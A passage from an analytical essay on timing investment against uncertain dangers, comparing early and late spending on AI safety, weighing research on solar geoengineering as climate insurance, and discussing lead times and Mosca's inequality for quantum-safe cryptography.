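| Probability of arrival in year 5 | 0.1 | below about 0.075 |
| Relevance of present work to an early arrival | 0.8 | below 0.48 |
| Others' work if the danger comes early | 50 | above 83 |
| Others' work if it comes late | 2,000 | below about 1,370 |
| Annual return on savings | 4% | above 5.2% |
| Chance of a usable warning before year 5 | 0 | above 0.23 |

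If every unit counts equally, the probability of early arrival must reach about 0.47 for spending now to be as good as waiting. With logarithmic returns and few others working on the early case, a probability of 0.075 is enough. Below a probability of about 0.044, even the first unit does more good if saved.

If the funder were certain of a warning in time to spend all 122 on fully relevant work, waiting would score 0.198, nearly twice as much as spending everything now. In Cook and Corlouer's fuller model, a six-month warning in which funders could spend 10% of their money improved the expected result by 36%, and a year's warning in which they could spend 20% improved it by 56%. Yet the best plan with a warning was to spend faster beforehand. Funders in that model could spend only part of their money after the warning, so savings could not replace earlier work as they do in the invented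 example.

The example also treats the savings as worthless if the danger never comes. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an EA Forum post, describes a model in which philanthropists can spend whatever is left on other good things after AI has arrived safely. In the invented example, waiting is as good as spending everything now if savings left over because the danger never came could do a little under half as much good elsewhere as they would have done against the danger in year 30.

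### Whether returns really are logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warned that his models depend quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If returns instead follow a square root, so that four times as much work achieves twice as much, the tenfold difference in total work counts for a factor of only √10, or about 3.2. With the same medians, the direct-value ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.04, almost a tie. In the invented example, spending everything now scores 0.60 and keeping everything scores 1.74, so waiting is much better.

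In another essay, Cotton-Barratt gathered evidence on whether returns are logarithmic. If they are, a field whose resources grow exponentially should produce results at a steady rate. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has also stayed roughly steady while research spending grew exponentially, though it is unclear how much of this is because researchers made the easier discoveries first.

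Returns seem to diminish more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a count of leading contributors is a crude measure of progress. Still, a field preparing for a danger that may come in five years is often new, and square-root returns remove most of the advantage of early work.

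Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically, which would strengthen the case for acting early. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post about how much extra thinking improves a plan, considers someone who generates many proposals and keeps the best. If the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the one before. This pattern can fail when a few proposals are vastly better than the rest and people can recognise them in advance.

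Assuming great uncertainty about difficulty makes more sense for research than for routine tasks. The cost of giving every household a water filter, for example, is fairly easy to estimate, and the second million filters will do about as much good as the first. For this kind of protection, the first comparison, which counted every unit equally, is more accurate, and waiting looks better.

A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the version of Cotton-Barratt's essay on the LessWrong forum, questioned two other parts of the model. Cotton-Barratt had also discussed a Pareto distribution, often used for quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, and the reader asked whether the difficulty of any known set of solved problems followed it. This objection weakens the model only slightly, because the Pareto distribution and the even logarithmic spread both make the value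 of an extra unit fall roughly as 1/*z*. The reader also doubted that technical progress is all or nothing. This second objection seems more serious for protections that come in degrees, such as a partly effective vaccine, where the first units may save many lives without solving the whole problem.

### Whether anyone can help in the early case

A problem may require some minimum amount of work or money. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines an unknown amount of research with 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work. Suppose the protection in the invented example needs at least 200 units. If the danger comes in year 5, acting early raises the funder's total from 50 units to 130, which is still too little, so the extra 80 units achieve nothing and the funder should have waited.

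In the model by Cook and Corlouer, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so early preparation adds little, further preparation adds a lot, and the curve flattens again near certainty. A funder with little money may then do best to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. Whether a harder problem favours waiting depends on the median arrival date. With a median of 2030, the best spending rate rose from about 25% of capital a year if AI safety was easy to about 35% if it was hard. With a median of 2050, it fell from about 15% if AI safety was easy to about 5% if it was hard.

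Cook and Corlouer also looked for cases in which a funder who expects the danger to arrive early should still save for a late arrival, because the early case is hopeless. They found that this was only occasionally the best plan. It required a low chance of success now, large gains achievable over the next few decades and a low risk of other disasters in the meantime. Influence over AI developers also had to stay affordable or matter little.

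Forethought suggests that the date a person should plan for depends on what they have to offer. Its essay compares scenarios in which AI might be doing all of the research that improves AI by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start work at once, so they can probably do most to prevent an AI takeover in the earliest scenario. Money is harder to use at short notice, because new projects need staff and new researchers need training. Forethought therefore advises funders to aim nearer to 2035. This counts against the example of the invented funder, which assumes that 100 of money can easily be turned into 80 units of protection within five years.

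Forethought also estimates that a future in which humanity avoids a takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden early arrival would make it easier for a few people to seize control. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. A difference of that size would reduce Cotton-Barratt's ratio from 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.5. The two people who produced the estimates called them guesses and said they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

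### Whether early work displaces other work

In the direct-value model, each extra unit counts as a full addition to the total, but other people may change what they do in response. A foundation that sees a problem receiving money may move its own grants elsewhere, and a researcher who takes the most promising question leaves a less promising one for the next person.

Displacement can change the ranking only if it is stronger in one scenario than in the other. If every unit of work displaces half a unit of other people's work in both scenarios, the value of early and late work falls by half and the ratio stays at 3.3. But if half of the early work in the invented example replaced what others would have done, the funder would add 40 units in year 5 instead of 80. That has the same effect as cutting the relevance factor to 0.4, which is low enough to make waiting better.

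Displacement may be greater if the danger comes late, because governments and philanthropists need time to notice a problem and set up programmes, and an early danger may arrive before they have done so. Forethought expects them to spend much more on preventing an AI takeover if AI arrives late, and thinks the world would then be more likely to manage without any one group's help. But visible spending on a young field can also attract other donors and recruits, as the growth model assumes, and this effect has more time to build if the danger comes late.

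### How forecasts have changed since 2015

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive early (by 2035) as late. That implies about an 18% chance of arrival by 2035, assuming AI came within seventy years. More than half of the twenty years to 2035 have now passed, and forecasters in 2026 generally think early arrival is much more likely than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues did.

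The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On these forecasts, arrival within twenty years of 2026 is now almost as likely as arrival later in the century.

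Other forecasters expect AI sooner. Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts a 76% probability on AI arriving within the current US presidential term or the next two, which makes early arrival at least three times as likely as late arrival. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier and described the model behind them as noticeably better. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence went from about fifty years away to about five over a five-year period, according to a graph that Ord reproduces. These forecasts concern different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable, but all of them make early arrival far more likely than the 2015 estimates did.

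If early and late arrival are equally likely and Cotton-Barratt's other medians still hold, his direct-value ratio rises from 3.3 to 15 and his growth ratio from 0.66 to 3, so both models favour work aimed at early arrival. But the other medians have probably changed too. In 2015 his colleagues thought that the late case had already received three times as much work as the early one. If the early case has now received three times as much as the late one, the growth ratio is 0.33, and the growth model again favours preparing for late arrival. For AI, the answer now depends more on how many people are already preparing for early arrival than on whether it is likely.

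### Planning for a wide range of dates

In "Broad Timelines", Ord argues against planning for a single date because well-informed people disagree about when AI will transform the world, and many of them are individually very unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. So even a planner who knew which expert to trust would face a wide range of dates.

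Ord compares a minister who picks the most convenient forecast to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Ord adds that if a government waits for the uncertainty to clear, it may have only crude emergency measures left.

He recommends hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more. He thinks specialists in AI safety and governance already hedge a lot, and may even be betting on early arrival at the expense of preparing for a late one.

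In the invented example, a hedge becomes less valuable as others adopt it. When others contribute 50 units to the early case, the best plan is to spend about 80 now. If they contributed 100, the best amount to spend now would fall to about 27, and if they contributed more than about 126, the funder should save everything. A government in a country with no preparations and a donor in a crowded field can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same forecast.

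Expecting AI too late may do more harm than expecting it too early. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used his spending model to calculate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken belief about when AI will arrive. A funder who was almost certain of a medium-term arrival achieved 40% more after learning that AI would probably come soon and changing plans. Correcting the opposite mistake gained 20%. The figures depend on his guesses about the model's inputs, but they suggest that a funder who can't tell which belief is right should lean somewhat towards planning for early arrival.

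Ord still wants the overall portfolio to include projects that need many years, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. The best option is often several times better than the next one, so it can lose a fair amount of expected value and still be the best choice.

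Work that prepares for transformative AI to arrive late also has to suit a different world. If it arrives in 2035, other companies may lead the field and other people will hold office. American limits on chip exports might have backfired by then by giving China thirteen years to build up its own industry. Ord concludes that people preparing for a late arrival should rely less on the details of current politics and technology, and should avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years. Cotton-Barratt similarly worried in 2015 that too much confident talk of early AI could make it harder to get attention for the later, more likely case.

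Some readers of the forum version of Ord's essay thought it gave early arrival too little weight. One of them put the chance that AI would fully automate its own research at about 25% within two and a half years and about 50% within five. This reader argued that early scenarios are riskier, so there is more to gain from working on them, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. In July 2026 Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected, but he still recommended a balanced portfolio.

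Another reader disputed Ord's view that specialists already hedge strongly against AI arriving early. This reader thought a real hedge would put more effort into delaying AI, because researchers are less likely to make it safe in time if it arrives early. Advanced AI may also bring other problems, and the reader had seen almost no research on how to solve them if it came soon.

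## Solar geoengineering research as insurance against rapid warming

Nobody knows exactly how much the planet will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide. If the climate proves more sensitive than most forecasts assume, dangerous warming will come decades before governments expect it. They could then cut emissions faster, but this would do little to bring the temperature back down, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) estimated that about 70% of each extra tonne remains after ten years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years.

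*Solar geoengineering* would cool the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight into space, without removing carbon dioxide. In the best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, high-flying aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective droplets, as it does after large volcanic eruptions. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) also describes proposals to brighten low clouds over the sea and to thin the high, icy clouds that trap heat.

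Solar geoengineering is attractive because it could cool the Earth quickly. In the year after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the Earth's average surface temperature fell by about 0.5°C. Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2012), in *Climate policy under uncertainty*, cite this as evidence that the climate responds quickly to a change in sunlight. They also cite preliminary estimates that solar geoengineering would cost 10 to 1,000 times less than achieving the same cooling by cutting emissions.

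### Researching, preparing and deploying

People who argue about solar geoengineering often mean different things by it. Some mean research, which uses computer models, laboratory work and small outdoor experiments to find out what the method would do. Others mean being ready to deploy it, which would require suitable aircraft, a supply of sulphur, instruments to monitor the results and some agreement about who decides. Still others mean deployment, which is cooling the planet, probably for decades.

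The insurance argument is strongest for research, which is cheap and may show that the method should never be used. A standing fleet of aircraft would cost more, need upkeep whether or not it ever flew, and alarm countries that did not control it. Deployment isn't insurance in this sense, since it would respond to a danger that had already arrived. On the EA Forum, Segall and Margetts, who manage a small advocacy group in this field, make an option-value argument for research and governance and say they don't advocate deployment.

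In the land example, the owner kept the option of preserving the land simply by not developing it. But a government can't secure the option of using solar geoengineering safely by doing nothing, because nobody yet knows whether safe use is possible. It has to pay for research to find out.

### Catastrophic tails

Weitzman gave the best-known economic argument for paying attention to extreme warming. His argument concerns *fat-tailed* probability distributions, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Under a normal distribution, which is thin-tailed, an outcome four standard deviations above the average is about 700 times less likely than one two standard deviations above it. Under a power law with exponent 3, doubling the size of an outcome makes it only 8 times less likely.

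Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about a distribution tends to fatten its tails. Even if warming follows a normal distribution, someone estimating its spread from a few observations should use a distribution with fatter tails, because the true spread may be larger than the estimate. Past data provide little information about extreme warming, so this uncertainty is hard to remove.

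Weitzman combined 22 published studies and estimated a roughly 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C, and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. When he added the gases that thawing permafrost and warming soils might release, the temperatures at those same probabilities rose to 10°C and 20°C. He called these estimates unbelievably crude.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions the expected loss is infinite, and people should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid it. Weitzman didn't recommend giving up that much. He thought analysts would have to put a finite value on the survival of civilisation, and that their results would depend heavily on the value they chose. He also called for well-funded studies and experiments on geoengineering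 as preparation for an emergency, though not as the main defence against warming.

William Nordhaus, whose own climate model was one of Weitzman's targets, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that a society with such a utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it would hit. He also worked out how fat the tail has to be. Let the probability density of very low consumption *c* be proportional to *c*^*k*, so that a smaller *k* means a fatter tail, and let α measure aversion to risk. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as

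α < *k* + 1.

To estimate *k*, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates ranged from about 2.4 for the very worst collapses to about 4.2 for all large ones. With *k* at 3, the theorem applies only if α is at least 4, which he thought higher than people's behaviour normally implies. This argument seems weaker than his others because economists' estimates of α vary enormously, as Gollier and colleagues noted. National collapses since 1950 may also be a poor guide to a global one.

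Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper limits on temperature from separate studies, which exaggerates the uncertainty if the studies are independent. For example, pooling a sample of 10 observations with one of 10,000 gives about the same certainty as the large sample alone, but averaging their margins of error makes the result look about eighteen times less certain. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and an upper limit on warming removes the infinite loss.

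Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique. He regarded the 22 studies as rival models of the climate, not as repeated samples from one model, and said he would still be worried if the 5% fell to 2%. His argument also did not need the loss to be literally infinite. He doubted that governments could wait to see how bad warming was and then correct course, because the gases would remain in the atmosphere. He thought geoengineering might be an exception, but warned that it had "its own fat-tailed problems".

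Nordhaus argued that a catastrophe should affect today's policy only to the extent that some policy can change it. If emissions cuts come too late in the worst cases and nothing else works, those cases give no reason to prefer one plan to another. Research on solar geoengineering could show whether another option would work. This case for research does not depend on who was right about infinite expected losses. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), the published version of his critique, also concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies, so each case needs its own numbers.

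### A hedge against high climate sensitivity

Moreno-Cruz and Keith supplied such numbers with a two-period model. In the first period, society decides how far to cut emissions without knowing how sensitive the climate is. It then learns this, and in the second period it decides how much solar geoengineering to use. They assume a 90% chance that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 2.6°C and a 10% chance that it warms the planet by 8.5°C. If nobody cuts emissions, the planet warms by about 3.5°C or 11.5°C by 2100.

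Damage in the model rises with the square of the warming, so the unlucky case is nearly 11 times as harmful as the likely one. The unlucky case has only a 10% probability but accounts for more than half of the expected damage from warming, so even a planner who cares only about averages has good reason to prepare for it.

A stripped-down version shows where the benefit comes from. It leaves out emissions cuts, running costs and damage that cooling can't undo, such as the acidification of the oceans. Let *D* be the damage from warming without geoengineering, *S* the side effects of cancelling all of the warming, and *g* the share that society actually cancels. If side effects also rise with the square of the amount used, the total damage is

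*D* × (1 − *g*)² + *S* × *g*².

It is lowest when *g* = *D* / (*D* + *S*). In the model's calibration, *D* is about 2% of world output in the likely case and 21.5% in the unlucky one. Suppose *S* is 3%, the amount Moreno-Cruz and Keith assume average warming would cost if nobody acted.

| Use of solar geoengineering | Damage in the likely case (% of world output) | Damage in the unlucky case | Expected damage |
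|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Amount fixed before the sensitivity is known | 1.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Amount chosen afterwards | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

If a society can choose how much warming to cancel after it learns the climate sensitivity, it cancels 40% in the likely case and 88% in the unlucky one. This lowers expected damage by 2.6% of world output, and nearly three-quarters of that gain comes from the unlucky case.

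The full model includes emissions cuts, ocean acidification and the cost of geoengineering, which Moreno-Cruz and Keith set at 1% of the cost of cutting emissions. If geoengineering had no side effects, it would reduce the expected cost of climate change by close to 85%, or about $1 trillion a year in a world economy of $50 trillion. If its side effects were as harmful as the warming it replaced, it would still reduce the cost by close to 50%. Even if they were 50% more harmful than that warming, society would use a lot of geoengineering in the unlucky case.

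Moreno-Cruz and Keith then estimated the value of knowing geoengineering's side effects in advance. They assumed the side effects were equally likely to be nil or as harmful as unchecked warming, and found that learning more could cut the overall cost of climate change by around 10%. The information was most valuable if it came before society decided on both emissions and geoengineering. Even a 5% saving would be worth about $25 billion a year, at a time when the world was spending less than $10 million a year on the research.

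They cautioned that nobody knew how effective the research would be, so they could not assume that learning would rise in proportion to spending. Their model also assumes a single decision-maker for the whole world, who considers the global average but not which regions lose rain. It leaves out the possibility that geoengineering is suddenly interrupted, as well as ethical objections to manipulating the climate. Most of these omissions make geoengineering look better. The calculation supports research, but it provides little evidence about whether real governments could use the results as sensibly as the model's decision-maker does.

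### What research has to find out

A government that had to decide today would not know how much sulphur to release. Current models differ by about a factor of two on how much a given release would cool the planet, according to *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026). About 40% of that disagreement comes from uncertainty about how the particles form and grow.

Sulphate particles used to reflect sunlight can damage the ozone layer. The sulphur eventually comes down as acid, though Moreno-Cruz and Keith cite work suggesting it would do little harm. Reflecting sunlight also cools the tropics too much and the poles too little, so it could cause drought in some regions even if the average temperature were exactly on target. Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026) mentions model results showing less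 rain in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and stronger tropical storms in the Atlantic.

A sudden stop would be dangerous for a different reason. The particles would soon be gone while the carbon dioxide remained, so warming that the programme had held back for decades would return within years, leaving farms and forests little time to adapt. Segall and Margetts describe a small, accidental version in which sulphur from ships' exhaust brightened clouds over the sea until 2020, when new rules to protect people's lungs removed most of it and measurable warming followed.

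Gruener's organisation, Reflective, published a plan in September 2026 for settling the technical questions. It lists 45 research activities and, as in drug trials, moves to a larger scale only after people have assessed the results at a smaller one. Researchers would start with models and laboratory work, then release roughly 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total, far too little to affect the climate at the surface, and watch the particles form. A larger, sustained release would then show how winds carry the particles around the world. Reflective estimates that the small releases and accompanying work could reduce uncertainty about cooling by about 25%, and that the total reduction would reach about two-thirds by the end of the larger stage.

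Only then could governments make a well-informed decision about whether to begin cooling, slowly and under constant measurement. Reflective estimates that reaching that point would take at least ten years and $370 million, even with as much of the work as possible done in parallel. A government that waited for proof of rapid warming in 2040 before starting the research therefore couldn't make that decision until 2050 at the earliest, unless it acted without the evidence. The minimum budget is $37 million a year, about a seven-hundredth of the $25 billion saving in the earlier calculation. The saving is many decades away and may never come, but it is so much larger than the budget that price is not the main objection to the research.

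### Weaker emissions cuts

Critics worry more that voters and politicians might put less effort into cutting emissions if they believe scientists are working on a cheap way to cool the planet. This resembles what insurers call *moral hazard*, the carelessness that comes from being covered.

Cutting emissions somewhat less might be sensible. Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh (2017), in *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon*, calculated the best policy for a society that can use solar geoengineering. That policy cuts emissions by up to eight percentage points less, and sets a carbon price up to 15% lower, than the best policy without solar geoengineering. The critics fear that society will scale back its emissions cuts much further, relying on a technology that may never work.

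With the damages that Moreno-Cruz and Keith assume, and with warming already at 3°C, about 0.05°C of extra warming would be enough to cancel the 5% saving from research, ignoring the money saved by cutting emissions less.

Experiments on individuals have given some reassurance. In a German study published in 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 people the chance to buy carbon offsets. Those who had first learned about stratospheric aerosols bought more offsets than those who hadn't, and they seemed to see the technology as a threat. The economist Joseph Aldy similarly argues in *Solar Climate Intervention*, a collection of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, that news of such a drastic measure may frighten people into doing more about emissions.

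But governments can face pressure from oil companies that a person buying offsets does not. Chip.pl describes a negotiation exercise at Queen Mary University of London that included a fictional campaign group funded by the fossil-fuel industry. The group claimed to support independent research while obstructing cooperation and weakening the scientists' position. The exercise shows how moral hazard might work through politics, though not how likely this is. I don't think the German result does much to answer that worry, because the people in the study had nothing to gain from higher emissions.

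### Pressure to deploy, and protection that fails

A research programme also creates careers, patents and companies that depend on its continuing. Reflective proposes that independent people outside the organisation set the exact conditions for each larger stage in advance, and that the work be stopped or repeated if the results don't meet them. These conditions would restrain a programme that accepted them, but a rival government or a private company could ignore them.

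Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, while the rules lag behind. In the London exercise, participants playing the United States and China rejected rules that might have limited their own research or helped the other side, and the delegates never reached an agreement. Reports of suspicious research flights led to accusations, and the delegates left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes, although some of the suspicions were false. Such rivalry may be a greater danger than a lone billionaire, since research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) found that rogue actors were unlikely to take control of the global temperature.

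The protection might also fail in the very case it is meant to cover. Suppose that geoengineering works as the table assumes in the likely case, but that nobody can use it in the unlucky one, because the cooling causes droughts that are too severe or because the world is too divided. The expected gain then falls from 2.6% of world output to 0.7%. Moral hazard would make this worse, because people would have emitted more in the belief that they were covered. Research can reduce the physical part of this risk by predicting the droughts, but it can do much less about the political part.

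### The case for a non-use agreement

In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed that governments agree not to use solar geoengineering. Governments would also agree not to fund its development, to ban outdoor experiments, to grant no patents on it, and to oppose its adoption by international bodies. Several hundred academics have signed a letter of support. They think that nobody can know the risks to every region well enough beforehand, and that the hope of a future remedy gives governments and industries an excuse to delay cutting emissions. They also argue that existing international institutions could not control the technology fairly, especially on behalf of poor countries, and that a programme might need stable cooperation for generations.

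Advocates of research find this last argument difficult because they can't answer it with laboratory results. They reply that refusing to learn also has risks. Zeckhauser and Wagner (2019), in *Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, argue that people tend to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from failing to act, and that a rational decision would weigh both equally. They compare the choice to that of a cancer patient considering a risky medical trial. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a patient who consents for herself, no government can consent for everyone whose rainfall might change.

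A ban on publicly funded development could also leave the knowledge in private or military hands. Whether a non-use agreement is better than open research depends largely on who would comply. If every capable country complied, the world would avoid a dangerous rivalry but lose a possible emergency measure. It might lose that measure without avoiding the rivalry if only the open and cautious countries complied.

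### What governments and donors have bought

In 2021 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended a federal research programme costing $100–200 million over five years. The programme would study public attitudes and governance as well as the science, and include ways to end the work if it looked unpromising. The upper figure is about $40 million a year, close to Reflective's minimum.

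Researchers at Harvard planned the best-known outdoor experiment, which would have released a kilogram or two of particles from a balloon to measure how they behaved. In 2021 they called off an equipment test in Sweden after objections from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. They ended the project in 2024 without running the experiment. The physical risk was tiny, and opponents objected mainly to where the research might lead and to the lack of consultation.

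Britain went further in 2025, when its Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. Mathur reports that the European Union has since invited bids for €35 million of work on detecting solar geoengineering, tracing its source and assessing its effects. This work would be useful even to a government that opposed the technology, because governments can't enforce a ban if they can't detect violations.

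Private ventures have moved towards deployment. Mathur describes the American startup Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" and had reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes of sulphur dioxide by 2025, an amount that US regulators called extremely small. Another company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million from investors in 2025 to develop its own particles and a way to disperse them. Investors normally want a return, and a company that sells only cooling has little reason to want research to lead to a decision against deployment.

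The field was more visible by late 2026, but no closer to agreement. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Mathur notes that the United Nations Environment Programme had concluded two months earlier that current evidence did not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change. Segall and Margetts estimate that governance and advocacy receive less than $15 million a year worldwide, although many of the hardest objections to the technology are political.

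### How far the comparison with insurance goes

As with other research on unlikely dangers, most of the expected benefit comes from a case that will probably never happen, and the work has to begin before anyone knows whether it will. Additional work is more valuable because the field is small, by the same reasoning as Cotton-Barratt's *p* × *n* / *r*. Research showing that the method could not work safely would also be useful, because governments would then know that they had to rely on cutting emissions and adapting to the remaining warming.

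Unlike a household's fire insurance, solar geoengineering is itself dangerous. It would affect everyone on Earth, including people who never agreed to it, and the knowledge of how to do it may change what governments do long before anyone deploys it. Buyers of ordinary insurance can mostly compare the premium with the expected benefit. Here the premium is research spending of a few tens of millions of dollars a year, but the more important drawbacks are political, and nobody has measured them well.

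## Research and preparation that cannot be hurried

More money would do little to shorten the ten years that Reflective allows for testing solar geoengineering. The patient funder in the invented example could likewise reach year 30 with 324 in the bank but too little time left to turn it into protection.

### Steps that have to follow one another

*Serial depth* is the number of steps in a task that people have to do one after another. Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project gives the example of a skyscraper, whose builders must put up the structure of one storey before starting the next. Research works the same way when each experiment depends on the result of the last. *Lead time* is the shortest time in which anyone could make a protection ready, however much they spent.

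Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, separates work that people can share from work that they can't. If a task contains *s* years of steps that must follow one another and *w* person-years of work that can be split up, then *n* people need

*T* = *s* + *w*/*n* years.

Suppose a protection needs three successive steps of two years each, plus 60 person-years of work that people can share. Ten people take 12 years, 20 people take 9, and 60 people take 7. A team of any size needs more than six years because of the successive steps, so the lead time is six years. Doubling the team from 10 to 20 saves three years, while doubling it from 60 to 120 saves only six months.

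Extra people can slow a project down. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Existing staff have to take time from their own work to train newcomers. A larger team also has more pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, with 45 pairs in a team of 10 and 190 in a team of 20. If coordination adds 0.01 years to the project for each team member, the fastest team in the example has about 77 people and takes a little over seven and a half years. A team of 200 takes 8.3 years. Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying. His law is about people who join late, so a funder can avoid some of the problem by hiring early.

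Money can sometimes remove a wait. If a step has four possible results, a team can prepare the next step for all four in advance and use the version that fits, at four times the cost. But if the next step also has four possible results, skipping both waits means preparing 16 versions of the step after that. Extra funding can therefore remove one wait near the end of a project much more easily than a long chain of waits.

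Ord was unsure how many years of head start this justifies. The business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how the benefit compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem. The invented example supports his doubt. If preparation takes six years, a funder preparing for a danger in year 30 has to start in year 24, when the savings have reached 256 instead of the 324 they would reach by year 30. If the relevance factor rises evenly from 0.3 to 1 over the thirty years, that money buys about 220 effective units, compared with 30 from spending everything now. Even if preparation takes twenty years, starting in year 10 would yield about 79.

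That calculation assumes the funder knows that the danger will come in year 30. A funder with only a probability distribution must choose what chance of being late to accept. Ord's median for transformative AI is about twelve years away, so a protection with a twelve-year lead time would be ready in time in roughly half of cases if work began today. A long lead time can also be a reason not to start. If the danger in year 5 needs a protection that takes six years, spending now won't stop it, and the insurance argument no longer applies.

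### Mosca's inequality

Websites, banks and messaging services use *public-key cryptography* to agree on secret keys and to sign documents and software. Its two most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve them efficiently. Nobody has built a large enough quantum computer, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once somebody does.

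The cryptographer Michele Mosca worded the rule in April 2015 as "If x + y > z, then worry", according to the security company Utimaco. Here *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years it takes to replace the current encryption, and *z* is how many years until a machine can break it.

Suppose messages have to stay secret for ten years, replacing the encryption takes eight, and a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in fifteen. Anything sent under the old encryption after year 5 will still need to be secret when the machine arrives, so the replacement has to be finished by year 5 and should have begun three years ago. An organisation that starts today finishes in year 8 and exposes three years of messages. Each further year of delay exposes another year of messages.

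Signatures are different because nobody can forge one until the machine exists. With *x* at zero, the same organisation has seven years to spare. This margin disappears for equipment that is hard to update. A sensor installed in year 12 with a built-in old signature check and a fifteen-year service life would accept forged software from year 15 until someone replaced it.

Mosca's inequality treats *z* as a known number. If the machine is equally likely to arrive in year 10, 15, 20 or 30, an organisation with *x* + *y* = 18 is too late in two cases out of four. The inequality also leaves out what the secrets are worth and what faster replacement would cost. And it can hold even when no start date would have been early enough. If someone is copying health records that must stay private for thirty years, a machine fifteen years away puts them at risk however quickly the hospital acts, though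 faster replacement still protects more of them.

### The machine, the deadlines and the change by 2026

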